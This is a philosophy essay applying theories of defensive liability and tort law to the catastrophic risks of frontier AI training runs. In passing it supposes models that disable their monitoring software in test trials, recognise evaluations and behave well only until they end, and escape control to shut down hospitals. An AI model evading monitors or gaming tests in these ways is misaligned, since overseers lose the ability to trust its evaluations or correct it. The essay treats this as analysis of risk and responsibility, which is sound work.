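|---|---|---|---|
| A drive that endangers one pedestrian | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| A training run that will kill either everyone or no one | 0.00001 | 82,000 | 0.00001 |
| A pollutant that endangers each person independently | 0.00001 | 82,000 | Almost 1 |

The complaint against the pollutant must be stronger than Pedestrian's complaint about the drive, because the polluter can be practically certain of killing tens of thousands of people. But it would be no stronger if people could complain only about their own chance of dying. Quong can avoid this result. He says that careful driving is permissible primarily because the probability of harming an innocent person is extremely low while the benefits of permitting the practice are very large. The pollutant fails this test because it is almost certain to harm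 innocent people. The training run, however, is no more likely than the drive to harm anybody, so if we look only at the chance of harming someone, we will miss the difference between killing one person and killing everyone.

Quong's theory can partly account for this difference. In a passage Otsuka quotes, Quong says that reasonable demands also depend on "the relative harms that others might suffer." If the run goes wrong, each person loses her children and friends as well as her own life, and nobody will be left to continue anything she cared about. She can therefore demand more than Pedestrian can, although her own chance of dying is the same. But it is hard to believe that her complaint is billions of times stronger than his. The loss also includes the people who would have been born later, who will never exist and so cannot make any demand.

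Quong could let different people's complaints add up. His discussion of the Duped Soldiers already assumes that numbers matter. But if complaints add up, it seems that benefits should too. The benefits of a run with 82,000 expected deaths would then outweigh the harms if the developer had good evidence that it would save 100,000 lives through better medicine, and each of us would have to accept a small risk for the sake of strangers. Some people will welcome that conclusion, but it moves Quong's theory away from what one person owes another and toward adding up harms and benefits. Bowen and Goodrich can handle scale more easily, because they ask only whether the act is impermissible overall and can count the whole loss without deciding whose complaint it is.

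Even in driving, a risk we would ignore on one occasion can become serious when people take it every day. If each trip carried a 0.00001 chance of killing somebody, a person who made two trips a day for fifty years would have about a 31% chance of killing someone during her life. Ordinary driving is much safer than that.

Now suppose that companies carry out fifty frontier training runs, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a worldwide disaster. These figures are illustrative, and estimates of the actual risk differ enormously. The chance that none of the runs causes a disaster is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, which leaves about a 4.9% chance of at least one.

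The total depends heavily on assuming that the runs' risks are independent. If all the danger came from one hidden flaw that would make either every run disastrous or none, the total would be only 0.1%, and a safe first run would be strong evidence that the others were safe too. But if each model is more capable than the last, later runs may be more dangerous, and the total could exceed 4.9%.

A single run at 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times as risky as the drive to the cinema, so a developer might fail Quong's test even if she does only one run. Lowering the risk of each run may not lower the combined risk if the number of runs rises. Five thousand independent runs at 1 in 100,000 again carry a combined risk of about 4.9%. Other people would face that combined risk even though each developer could truthfully say that her own run made very little difference.

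Quong seems able to deal with this, because he judges practices as well as single acts. If people can reasonably demand that developers stop or limit a practice that has a 4.9% chance of ending in disaster, they can demand this of the developer about to start the seventeenth run. She cannot answer that her share of the risk is only 0.1%. But to say this, Quong would have to count the risk of the whole practice, whereas in his defense of driving he counts the risk of one careful trip.

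### One trip, and driving in general

One of the main objections from Frowe, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites for criticism of Quong's view of driving, is that he considers the risk of Driver's own trip but the benefits of everyone's trips. If the road is icy, Driver can't justify her trip by saying that driving is usually safe. Frowe sees no reason to treat the benefits differently. If Driver is going out to see a film, she can't count the value of bus services and deliveries as a benefit of her trip. If she could, it would be puzzling that such large benefits justify only trips with very small risks.

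Frowe supports this with another light-switch case. An explosion at a power station is causing electrical surges. A surgeon can save a patient only by turning on the light in the operating theater, which has a 0.01 chance of giving somebody else moderate burns. Frowe supposes that the other person would have to accept this risk to save the patient's life, so the surgeon may turn on the light. The surgeon's justification does not apply to a man at home who imposes the same risk to light his hall, even though he is also flipping a light switch.

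Frowe also compares Driver with a horse rider and a recreational hunter. Each has a 0.00001 chance of threatening Pedestrian's life, and each expects an afternoon of moderate enjoyment. She thinks all three have the same justification, even if guns do more harm than good overall and cars do more good than harm. If Driver were on her way to murder her husband, the risk to Pedestrian would be unjustified no matter how carefully she drove. She would wrong Pedestrian by imposing that risk, but he could not kill her just to prevent it, because killing her would be disproportionate.

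We can apply the objection to two developers whose training runs each carry a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster. One is training a model to design antibiotics for infections that no existing drug can cure. The other wants to match a rival's model that customers can already use. If the benefits of AI development as a whole count, both developers can appeal to the antibiotics. On Frowe's view, the second developer can count only what her own run is likely to add, which may be somewhat lower prices and a larger market share for her company. Those benefits could justify a very small risk to a few people, but they seem a poor reason for imposing the same risk on everybody.

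The second developer has a reply that Driver lacks. Frowe considers whether trips might support one another, since we would have no roads if too few people used them. She answers that industrialized countries have far more drivers than they need to sustain their roads. Training runs may be more closely connected. Engineers learn from one model how to build the next, income from ordinary customers can pay for scientific work, and a chemist may use the same general-purpose model as an advertiser. These are consequences of the particular run, so Frowe can count them. But the developer must also count the dangers her run contributes to. If it helps other companies build riskier models, it would be arbitrary to include the medicines those models might discover and leave out the disasters they might cause.

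People's reasons for taking a risk also affect how we judge them. McMahan considers an ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control on the way to an accident, and he sees why we might hesitate to call this driver liable. But he cannot find a principled way to separate drivers who are liable from those who are not. People taking a child to the doctor, people taking a sick dog to the vet, and philosophers on their way to give a talk all fall between the ambulance driver and the cinema-goer. In a later statement of his view, quoted by Otsuka, McMahan mentions that the careful driver had no moral reason to make her trip.

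Otsuka suggests that the ambulance driver's role might matter. Frowe similarly raises the possibility that paramedics are special because the rest of us have appointed them to carry out duties we all have. An AI developer with a medical project may have an excellent reason to take a risk, but usually nobody has appointed her to take it. A public laboratory with a legislature's mandate would be closer to an ambulance service, though people in other countries would have given it no mandate.

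Quong replied to Frowe in 2022, in the same article where he answered Otsuka, but his book already contains the materials for a reply. As Quong understands rights, we have to ask what people in general can demand about a type of act. The man in his hall cannot know which flip is the dangerous one, so demanding that he avoid it amounts to demanding that he never turn on a light. That demand would apply to everybody, and we have to consider what everybody would lose by obeying it. On this reading, the surgeon's work counts as part of what people would lose under a general duty to leave light switches alone, not as a justification for turning on the light in the hall.

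Frowe anticipates a related defense, that we should permit all careful driving because checking everyone's reasons for driving would be too expensive. She replies that the expense of stopping people from taking a risk does not justify the risk. Privacy might also forbid us to check their reasons, but that would not justify the risk either. The argument from the light switch is better, because it concerns what the agent can know and not what the authorities can check, but it does not fully meet her objection. Driver cannot tell whether her car will go out of control, but she does know that she is going to the cinema. People could demand that she avoid frivolous trips without demanding that she never drive. Quong needs a reason to judge careful driving as one type and not divide it by purpose.

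Quong might say that life would be intolerable if we had to weigh the benefits of every short trip. Frowe partly agrees, since she allows that avoiding tiresome calculations may sometimes justify a very small risk. This is a good point about driving, but it hardly applies to frontier training runs, which are few and expensive, and which companies plan in advance. Explaining what a run is for and why it is worth the danger would add little to the work a developer has to do anyway. So even if Quong is right about driving, people can reasonably demand that developers justify each run.

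The alternative is to argue about what type of act a training run is. A developer will prefer a broad description, such as "writing useful software", because acts of that type have huge benefits and a tiny average risk. Her critics will prefer "training a system more capable than any that people have learned to control". Both descriptions are true, so Quong would have to explain which one determines our rights. The light-switch argument gives us some reason to make the description as specific as the developer's evidence allows, and she knows that her work differs from writing a calendar app.

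A developer who cannot use Driver's defense is not automatically liable on Quong's account. She may have a lesser-evil justification. If her run is instead impermissible, her liability depends on the disputed fourth step of the procedure. The comparison with driving matters much less for McMahan, because he holds the careful driver liable too. Frowe's view is close to his, since she thinks Driver may take a small risk for her own benefit only if she is willing to bear the foreseeable harm when it goes wrong.

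## The tiger keeper, and risks whose costs cannot be made good

A developer who cannot use the careful driver's defense might appeal instead to Quong's discussion of "abnormally risky" activities, such as keeping tigers. Hardly anyone but the owner benefits from a tiger, and it may maul somebody however careful she is. Quong suggests that keeping one could still be permissible if society had a fair way of sharing the costs, such as a tax to compensate people whom careful owners had harmed.

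Tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause, has a similar category called strict liability. Victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the other person failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability they don't. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons 2009) explains that the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities and to wild animals. But legal liability is only a duty to pay, so a tiger owner doesn't lose any protection against violence just because he owes a neighbor for his hospital bill.

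Still, a scheme for sharing costs could affect whether the owner is liable in Quong's sense. Suppose an earthquake frees her tiger in a country with the tax. If the tax made it permissible to keep the animal, her neighbors had no right against her keeping it, so she is in the same position as the careful driver. Without the tax, they could reasonably demand that she not keep a tiger, and by keeping one she acts as if they had no such right.

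### Who pays for the fence

Frowe sees nothing morally special about tigers. She would judge keeping one by its own risk and benefit, as she judges driving or hunting. On her view, even in ordinary activities, a person may impose an incidental risk for her own benefit only if she is willing to bear at least its foreseeable costs.

In Frowe's example, a driver called Bobby crashes into Alice's fence when his brakes fail through no fault of his own. Most people think Bobby owes Alice for the repair. Alice is unlikely to accept that he needn't pay because driving benefits everyone. Frowe adds that if Alice could save the fence by doing proportionate damage to Bobby's car, she could do so without owing him anything.

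Quong thinks that if Pedestrian has no right against the risk of a careful drive, he has no right against the resulting harm either. Frowe separates these rights. Pedestrian cannot demand that Driver stay at home, but he can demand that she not make him bear the harm her trip causes. So Frowe thinks Driver may not fight back when Pedestrian throws the grenade. Separating the rights also lets her explain why people may play frisbee in the park, which Quong's list of considerations did not explain. She thinks they may play if they will pay for what they break.

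Quong gave three objections to this kind of view in his book. One is that compensation is about distributing costs fairly and liability to defensive harm is not, so we cannot infer one from the other. Frowe replies that many philosophers think fairness matters to both. If Bobby ought to bear the cost of his own risk, that explains both why he must pay Alice afterwards and why she may damage his car beforehand.

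Steel, in *Defensive and Remedial Liability*, supports her with two cases. In the first, you are about to inject me with a poison that has a 75% chance of killing me, and I can stop you only by breaking your arm. In the second, you have already injected me, and I can get the antidote only by breaking your arm. It is hard to see why my permission to break your arm should have a different basis in each case, even though I am preventing an injury in the first and treating it in the second.

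Quong also objects that defensive force is an unreliable way to shift costs. Courts can make it likely that victims receive money, but many victims cannot defend themselves, and some are much better at it than others. Frowe answers that defense and compensation work together, so driving is permissible if enough potential victims can use one or the other. Steel adds that the reliability of defense is an empirical matter. If every car had a device that could repel out-of-control vehicles, we might well think nobody may drive without accepting the risk of being repelled.

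Quong's remaining objection is that even if the law imposes strict liability on an activity, the activity might have been permissible without that liability. Frowe's argument doesn't rely on the law, which might excuse Bobby only because courts don't have time to hear a case about every broken fence. She asks Quong what else could explain why people may play frisbee.

### When nobody can pay

Steel explains that the prospect of compensation can make a risk permissible because it makes the possible outcome less bad for the people exposed. Suppose compensation would cover 90% of what a tiger's victims lose. An owner who can pay it imposes the same expected loss on her neighbors as an owner who can pay nothing but whose tiger is a tenth as likely to escape. So if compensation is impossible, the risk has to be smaller to be acceptable.

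The largest harms from AI could exceed what any developer owns, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to sue. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A company with $500 billion could pay about 3% of that. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants the law to treat frontier AI development like keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite. But he accepts that a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

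A broader scheme could cover some disasters that a single company could not. An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. A government could also fund compensation through taxes, as Quong suggests for tigers. Taxing developers would be fairer than taxing the general public, since otherwise the victims would help pay for a risk they never agreed to.

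None of these schemes would help if a disaster destroyed the economy or the courts. Even after a smaller disaster, money cannot bring back the dead, which is one reason Frowe thinks victims may defend themselves rather than wait for compensation. But most people could not defend themselves against an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, so in the worst cases they could use neither of the mechanisms she relies on, self-defence and compensation.

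Weil proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, for accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. He calculates that if there were 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be ten times that loss. These damages might give companies a strong reason to be careful, but they would not spread the costs of a catastrophe, because the money would go to people hurt in earlier accidents. On Quong's view, punitive damages could help justify a developer's work only by making a catastrophe less likely.

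If fair cost-sharing is a condition of taking the risk, a developer cannot meet that condition for the worst outcomes. By going ahead, she seems to treat people as if they had no right against her doing so. She can reply that a small enough risk needs no such scheme, since nobody has to set up a compensation fund before turning on a light. Quong could accept this, but because the loss could be everyone's life, the probability would have to be low enough to make the risk acceptable without compensation.

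Frowe cannot accept the reply so easily, because she requires even the careful driver to be willing to bear the costs. Willingness alone is too weak a test, since a founder can promise to pay for the end of the world and never have to do it. But if the driver must also be able to pay, ordinary drivers fail the test too, because they cannot compensate the people they kill. Frowe can say that enough victims of driving have some remedy. But that answer appeals to driving as a whole, and she criticized Quong for using the benefits of all driving to justify a single trip. It also doesn't work for a training run that will kill either everyone or no one.

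If the developer acts impermissibly, her liability on Quong's account again depends on the disputed fourth step of the procedure. A different problem arises if she has excellent evidence that a fund would cover the damage, but the fund turns out to be a fraud. Like Resident, the householder who attacked the innocent twin, she had evidence that people had no right that she refrain, but in her case nothing suggested that anyone had forfeited or waived a right. Quong asks what rights people have in general before he asks whether someone has lost one, and the fund seems to bear on the first question. If so, she is closer to the careful driver than to Resident, and she is not liable.

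### Strict liability or negligence

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis 2026). It would declare the development, training and release of frontier AI models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. They could not argue in their defense that the model had acted autonomously. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them.

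The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives. It also argues that victims could not realistically prove negligence, because the companies hold the evidence. One of the bill's stated purposes is to make the people whose activity creates the risk bear the costs of catastrophe, which is close to Frowe's view. But the bill does not require developers to buy insurance or pay into a fund, although according to its findings the harm could be too great for victims or the businesses using a model to absorb or insure against. The bill would therefore establish who owes compensation without ensuring that they can pay it. A large company could probably pay for a disaster just above the $1 billion threshold, but not for one that cost trillions.

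In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence as the basis for governing developers through tort law. He objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause even though other people receive many of the benefits. A company might then restrict a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses, because it would pay for reasonable mistakes but capture only part of the value of correct diagnoses. Quong gives a similar reason for excusing careful drivers, which is that the practice of driving also benefits people who never drive.

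Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives poor incentives when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the other, which is more profitable, has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release could persuade a jury that the company had taken reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing.

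Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow, because courts usually ask whether someone took proper precautions and not whether she should have done the activity at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a British judge who wrote in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. A court could similarly find a developer negligent for releasing a model that nobody knew how to make safe.

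This legal argument does not settle what developers morally owe. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between injurer and victim, partly because prevention may matter far more when risks are enormous. He could be right that negligence law would produce better incentives even if a careful developer had a moral duty to compensate her victims. He also argues that lawsuits are not enough, since the prospect of being sued can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing dangers, and he calls for regulation that applies before any harm occurs. If no one could pay for a catastrophe, reducing its probability is also the most promising way to make the risk acceptable on Quong's view.

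### People who would never exist

Many philosophers think the loss of future generations would be among the worst things about extinction. But people who never exist hold no rights, so on Quong's account that loss cannot make a developer liable. The account still applies to extinction, because an AI disaster that killed everyone would violate the rights of the people alive now.

The account has more trouble with harm to the distant future that violates no living person's rights. Bowen and Goodrich imagine that Alma chooses a policy of depleting resources. Life will be slightly better for the next century and much worse several centuries later, though still worth living. Her choice changes who is born, so the people living in the depleted world would not have existed if she had conserved resources. She has not made them worse off, and it is hard to say whom she has wronged. Yet her choice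 seems seriously impermissible, and Bowen and Goodrich think we would not wrong her by harming her to some degree to prevent it.

Bowen and Goodrich give two reasons to think that harming Alma would not infringe her rights, and so that we have more than a lesser-evil justification for it. First, we would not owe her compensation, though we normally would if we had infringed her rights. Second, if we could stop her by harming either her or a bystander, Bea, we should harm Alma, even if she would suffer slightly more than Bea would, whereas a lesser-evil justification would require us to do whatever causes less harm.

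They conclude that a person can be liable without threatening to wrong anyone, if her act is impermissible, all things considered. They apply the same reasoning to someone who chooses to cause human extinction and to a man who tortures his cat. They argue that we would not wrong the man by stamping on his foot to make him stop, even if animals had no rights.

Quong could resist the argument from compensation by borrowing Clark's suggestion that people can lose their claim to compensation while keeping the right itself. The comparison with Bea is harder for him to answer. He might say that we should harm Alma because she is to blame for the problem, but he would then have to explain why that matters so much if she has not lost any rights as a result.

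The disagreement would matter for a developer whose system left later generations much poorer without wronging anyone alive today. She would not be liable on Quong's account, but Bowen and Goodrich could hold her liable if releasing the system was impermissible. Frowe's view would not easily apply, because the developer could not compensate people for living in a poorer world if they would never have existed otherwise. Bowen and Goodrich raise a similar difficulty for McMahan, who compares liability to defensive harm with liability to pay compensation. Their own condition is necessary but not sufficient for liability, so they would still have to show that the developer was responsible for the outcome and that the harm imposed on her was proportionate.

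## The caller with the rigged phone, and researchers whose evidence supports safety

The driver and the tiger keeper know that they are taking a risk. But in Phone, a case that Christie quotes from Quong's book, Albert is deciding whether to press a button on his phone and does not believe that this could hurt anyone. If he had an advanced degree in electronics, he would see that somebody might have turned the phone into a detonator for a bomb.

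Quong writes that people with the right training would conclude from the same evidence that there is a risk. But because Albert lacks that training, the risk does not seem foreseeable to him "in the evidence-relative sense". This matters because Quong thinks only someone morally responsible for a threat can be liable. He told Public Ethics Radio that an unconscious person pushed off a cliff cannot violate the rights of the person below, any more than a boulder can. Albert is awake and chooses to press the button, but he is no better able to foresee what it will do.

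Albert would not be liable even if he were responsible, because none of his evidence is about anyone lacking a right. A researcher who has estimated the chance that her AI system will cause a catastrophe can use only this second defense. She knows there is some risk, so she cannot call it unforeseeable.

In a nearly identical case, a terrorist has rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. McMahan agrees with Quong that the caller is not liable. McMahan thinks this because the caller has no reason at all to suspect danger, whereas a careful driver knows that cars sometimes go out of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this looks like a difference of degree. The caller cannot rule out that his phone is rigged, though the chance is even smaller than the driver's chance of killing someone. It is odd for the difference between two tiny probabilities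 to settle whether a person is liable to be killed.

On the moral responsibility account, a researcher may even make her position worse by studying the risk. Otsuka's version holds a person liable only if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that what she is doing is dangerous. Someone who spends a month on a risk assessment and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million is aware of a danger, while a colleague who never thought about it may not be. Otsuka could reply that the colleague ought to have been aware, but he would still have to hold the diligent researcher liable if the catastrophe happened.

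Quong can treat her diligence as a point in her favor. Suppose her evidence supports the figure of 1 in 10 million, and the expected benefits justify that risk even when everyone's rights are given full weight. Then she hasn't treated anyone as if they lacked rights. If the system escapes anyway and starts shutting down hospitals, she keeps all her rights, even though people are dying because of what she did. The people in danger may still defend themselves, as Pedestrian may against the careful driver. Others could justify harming her by appealing to the number of lives at stake, but not to her liability.

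A chance of 1 in 10 million may still be too high. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on when developers are negligent, mentions a disputed formula under which a person is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the expected benefit. With a probability of 1 in 10 million and a possible loss of all 8.2 billion human lives, P × L is 820 lives. Quong does not simply multiply and compare, but on any reasonable view a training run with that risk would need a serious purpose.

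### What a person can be expected to know

According to the abstract of *The Morality of Defensive Force*, our rights depend partly on the evidence we can reasonably expect others to have, which may be more than they actually have. Suppose Albert had lied about his education to get a job checking phones for explosives. He still could not see the tampering, but people could reasonably expect him to know what a phone inspector knows, so he could not plead ignorance as easily as an ordinary caller.

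The law may treat AI developers similarly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that developers, as experts, probably face a different standard of care from everyday users. It adds that standards are emerging for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). As these practices become normal, it becomes harder for a developer to say that she couldn't have been expected to have their results.

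People who work on the same model can have very different evidence. Imagine an engineer who only works on speeding up data exchange between chips. She has read her company's safety report, which describes no serious problems. The lead scientist has also seen internal tests in which the model switched off its monitoring software in 6 of 400 trials. The engineer would understand those results at once if she saw them. Albert is in the opposite position, since he is holding the phone but could not interpret what he saw if he opened it.

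Quong's comment on Phone is about expertise, but it seems to apply to access as well, because in both cases the person cannot foresee the danger. So on Quong's account, the engineer is not liable if the model later causes a disaster by evading its monitor. The lead scientist might be liable, since her evidence did not support a very low estimate of the risk, and her case belongs with those of people who ignore warnings.

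The engineer is somewhat more aware of the danger than Albert. She will know that many people in her field think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so she needs some reason to trust the company's report. Usually she has one. Nobody can check everything, and a flight attendant does not have to inspect the engines before takeoff. But her reason is weaker if the company has hidden bad results before, or if the colleagues who ran the tests have just resigned.

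Expertise can also clear someone of liability. Perhaps the lead scientist knows that in all six trials a bug in the testing software turned off the monitor before the model did anything. An outsider who had seen only the number would have evidence of danger, while the scientist would have good evidence that it was a false alarm.

Sometimes the evidence of danger is split between people. Suppose one team discovers that the model can evade its monitor, but believes the company has other safeguards. A second team knows the company has removed the other safeguards, but believes the monitor works. Neither team has strong evidence of danger, although anyone who knew both facts would. On Quong's account, nobody is liable unless someone, most plausibly the lead scientist, could reasonably be expected to put the facts together. An executive who kept the teams apart so that nobody would find out could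 hardly use ignorance as a defense.

Christie uses Phone to argue that defenders cannot always apply Quong's account. He imagines a Betty who knows that the button will set off the bomb and kill an innocent person, and who can stop Albert only by killing him. She has never met him, so she cannot tell whether he has the training to see the risk, and therefore whether he is liable. If she kills him because of misleading evidence that he is an expert, she makes the same sort of mistake as Resident. Quong would have to say that she becomes liable herself, however reasonable the mistake was. On the culpability account, she would not lose any rights by making a reasonable mistake.

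Quong can reply that what Betty may do depends on her own evidence, so she doesn't have to be omniscient to act permissibly. But she could still lose her own rights because of her mistake. The same is true of an outsider who treated the engineer as though she had seen the internal results.

### When a clean test is evidence of safety

Albert has no evidence that his phone is a bomb, and he has a great deal of evidence that it isn't, because people press buttons on their phones billions of times a day and almost never blow anything up. A researcher training the most capable model yet has no comparable record. If she has never looked for dangerous behavior, she has no evidence of danger, but she also has no reason to think that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 million.

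Passing a test is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose a researcher starts with good reason to think that there is a 1% chance that her model is dangerous, and that safe models always pass the test. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, then after a pass the chance that hers is dangerous falls to

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99), or about 0.1%.

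If the test catches only 10% of dangerous models, the chance that this model is dangerous falls only to about 0.9%, so she has learned very little. A test can be this weak if dangerous models recognize it and behave well until it is over. Running it a thousand more times would not help, because the same model would probably recognize it every time.

Even good tests cannot easily show that a probability is tiny. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

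A researcher who says that the risk is far smaller than this must be relying on an argument as well as on tests. She might argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or that it could not copy itself out of the company's computers, but her argument could be wrong. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 million if the argument is sound and 5% if it is unsound, and there is a 10% chance that it is unsound. Her overall estimate should then be about 0.5%, which is 50,000 times the figure she started with. She can defend a very low estimate only if she is almost certain that her argument is sound.

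The same uncertainty affects the benefits. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against presuming that developers can accurately predict good outcomes when their lawyers argue that they could not have predicted the harm. A researcher who justifies a training run by the medicines she expects it to produce must take predictions of harm just as seriously. If she thinks nobody can forecast what the model will do, she should be much less confident about the medicines too.

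### What researchers can point to in 2026

Some of the evidence available to researchers comes from developers' alignment assessments, which describe how a model behaves when testers look for deception, sabotage and similar conduct. Developers also publish risk reports, which estimate the overall danger by combining these findings with evidence about the model's abilities and the company's safeguards. Both can be evidence of safety because they describe tests that might have found problems.

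Developers acknowledge that tests cover only some of the situations a model will meet, and that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. A company that assesses its own product also has an interest in the result. An assessment of a finished model is better evidence about releasing that model than about training the next one. A researcher about to start a larger training run can cite the previous model's good behavior, but any new abilities that make the next model more valuable may also make it dangerous in new ways.

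Other evidence concerns the world in which people will use the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. If they are right, people may have time to notice and correct problems before they become catastrophic.

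This is a good reason to lower one's estimate of a sudden worldwide disaster. It is a weaker reason to think a particular training run is safe, because an argument about AI's effects in general does not rule out an unusually dangerous model. It is also less reassuring about someone using a model to attack a hospital next week, which requires very little organizational change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. A researcher who relies on society to adapt therefore needs evidence that people are building the defenses she is counting on.

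How much evidence a researcher needs depends on what she is doing. Someone who adapts a small model to read X-rays can probably show that it has no realistic way to cause a catastrophe, although it may still misdiagnose patients. This is much harder to show for someone training the most capable model in the world. She may honestly believe that it is safe without having evidence that the risk is as low as Quong's defense of her requires.

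### The man whom a shooter takes for a mannequin

Even a researcher with excellent evidence of safety might be liable if Clark is right. In *"As If": Reasonable Mistakes and Defensive Liability* (*Free & Equal*, 2026), he argues that Quong's account is too narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that people can become liable through mistakes about whether their acts endanger anyone, as well as mistakes about who has rights. Clark raises a related problem about people who wrongly think they are preventing a greater evil.

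A variation on Resident's case shows the force of his objection. A woman on a film set has to shoot a mannequin with a real rifle. All her evidence indicates that she is aiming at the mannequin, but her target is a man in the same costume who has fallen asleep. Like Resident, she is blameless and about to kill an innocent person. Yet the removal test treats them differently, because Resident needed evidence that his visitor had lost a right, while she needed only evidence that nobody was there.

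It is hard to see why this should matter to the man in the costume. Quong thinks that if the man wakes up and can save himself only by breaking the shooter's arm, he may do it, but not because she is liable. If Resident attacked him instead, he could break Resident's arm without infringing any of Resident's rights. Resident's mistake is also factual in an obvious sense. He knows that innocent people have a right not to be stabbed, and is wrong only about who is at the door. Lang thinks the "as if" condition lacks a moral rationale, and could cite this pair of cases in support.

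Quong's best reply begins with his view that rights depend on what people can reasonably demand, which he defends in his half of his exchange with Frowe. Walking up to a mannequin before firing a rifle at it takes almost no effort, so people can reasonably demand that shooters do it. A shooter who doesn't acts against that demand. Her act isn't permissible on her evidence, so she never passed the removal test.

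Now suppose that she did check, and that a second before she fired, the man came through a trapdoor and took the mannequin's place. It is much less obvious that she is liable. She resembles the man at home who turns on a light and unforeseeably burns his neighbor. Quong can say that nobody had a right against her doing something that every reasonable check had shown to be harmless. So the original case may seem to support Clark mainly because we suspect that she was careless. Christie made the same complaint about Resident.

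This reply has a drawback. If a bystander could save the sleeping man only by killing the shooter who had checked, Quong would have to treat both the shooter and the man as innocent, so the bystander could not side with the man because the shooter was liable. Some people will think the bystander should obviously side with the man. Another problem is that Quong's reasoning might excuse Resident, since Otsuka argued that nobody can reasonably demand that Resident wait to be murdered.

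The reply makes the researcher's liability depend on what checks people could reasonably demand of her. If she did those checks and they supported a very low estimate, she is in the same position as the shooter who looked. If she didn't run an inexpensive test that would have revealed the danger, she is not a researcher whose evidence supports safety, and the question is whether she is liable for failing to investigate.

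Clark's objection also needs a limit. If every mistake about danger can make a person liable, then Albert is liable for pressing the button and the man at home is liable for turning on the light. Requiring that a person be aware of some risk would exempt them but not the researcher, since she had estimated the risk. However, this requirement is very close to the moral responsibility account and has the same trouble with tiny differences in probability. Without it, we arrive at Thomson's causal account.

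### Acting "as if" somebody lacks a right

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark also argues that the most plausible understanding of treating someone "as if" she lacks rights supports Thomson's causal account better than Quong's.

One can argue for this conclusion from how we ordinarily use "act as if". Someone who goes out without an umbrella acts as if it will stay dry, whether or not she has seen the forecast, because we mean only that her behavior would make sense if it stayed dry. Similarly, we may say that a killer acts as if his victim had no right not to be killed, because the lack of that right is what would have made the killing acceptable in the circumstances. On this reading, Albert, the shooter and the researcher all act as if their victims lack rights, no matter how good their evidence is.

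Christie reads the phrase differently. He thinks we ordinarily judge how someone treats others partly by what she believes, so a person who kills out of hatred shows disrespect even if her evidence favors the act. Since people can use "as if" to describe a person's beliefs, her evidence or simply what she does, Quong cannot defend his account by appealing to the wording and has to explain why evidence matters.

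On the causal account, a researcher's evidence makes no difference to whether she is liable. If her system is about to kill people, she is as liable after a year of careful testing as a reckless colleague would be. Betty therefore needs to know only that Albert's phone will set off a bomb, and can ignore his education. Outsiders likewise would not need to find out who at an AI company had seen which results, but they would need to know that the system was going to cause a catastrophe. When the evidence for safety is excellent, hardly anyone can know that beforehand. So even if the causal account is true, it does not give people grounds for treating such a researcher as liable while her system still looks safe.

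Thomson's critics also object that if a person can violate a right merely by falling on someone, it seems that a falling stone can too, since stones have no right to kill people either. Thomson's defenders can restrict the account to moral agents. The Encyclopedia adds that people sometimes fail in their duties without exercising their agency, as when someone forgets a promise to meet a friend for lunch. This may help answer the objection about the stone, but it helps less with Albert because, unlike the person who made the promise, he had no way of knowing what he was supposed to avoid.

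Thomson's causal account also has difficulty with people who block a victim's escape. Most of us think that someone who maliciously blocks the way out of a burning building is liable to defensive harm, but that someone who is innocently in the way is not. Thomson agrees that we may not harm the innocent person. But both people play the same causal role, so if agency is irrelevant to violating rights, she has no obvious way to distinguish them. Suppose engineers are rushing to shut down an escaped AI system, and a night guard who knows nothing about it has locked the only door. If a malicious guard would have been liable for locking it, the causal account seems to make this one liable too.

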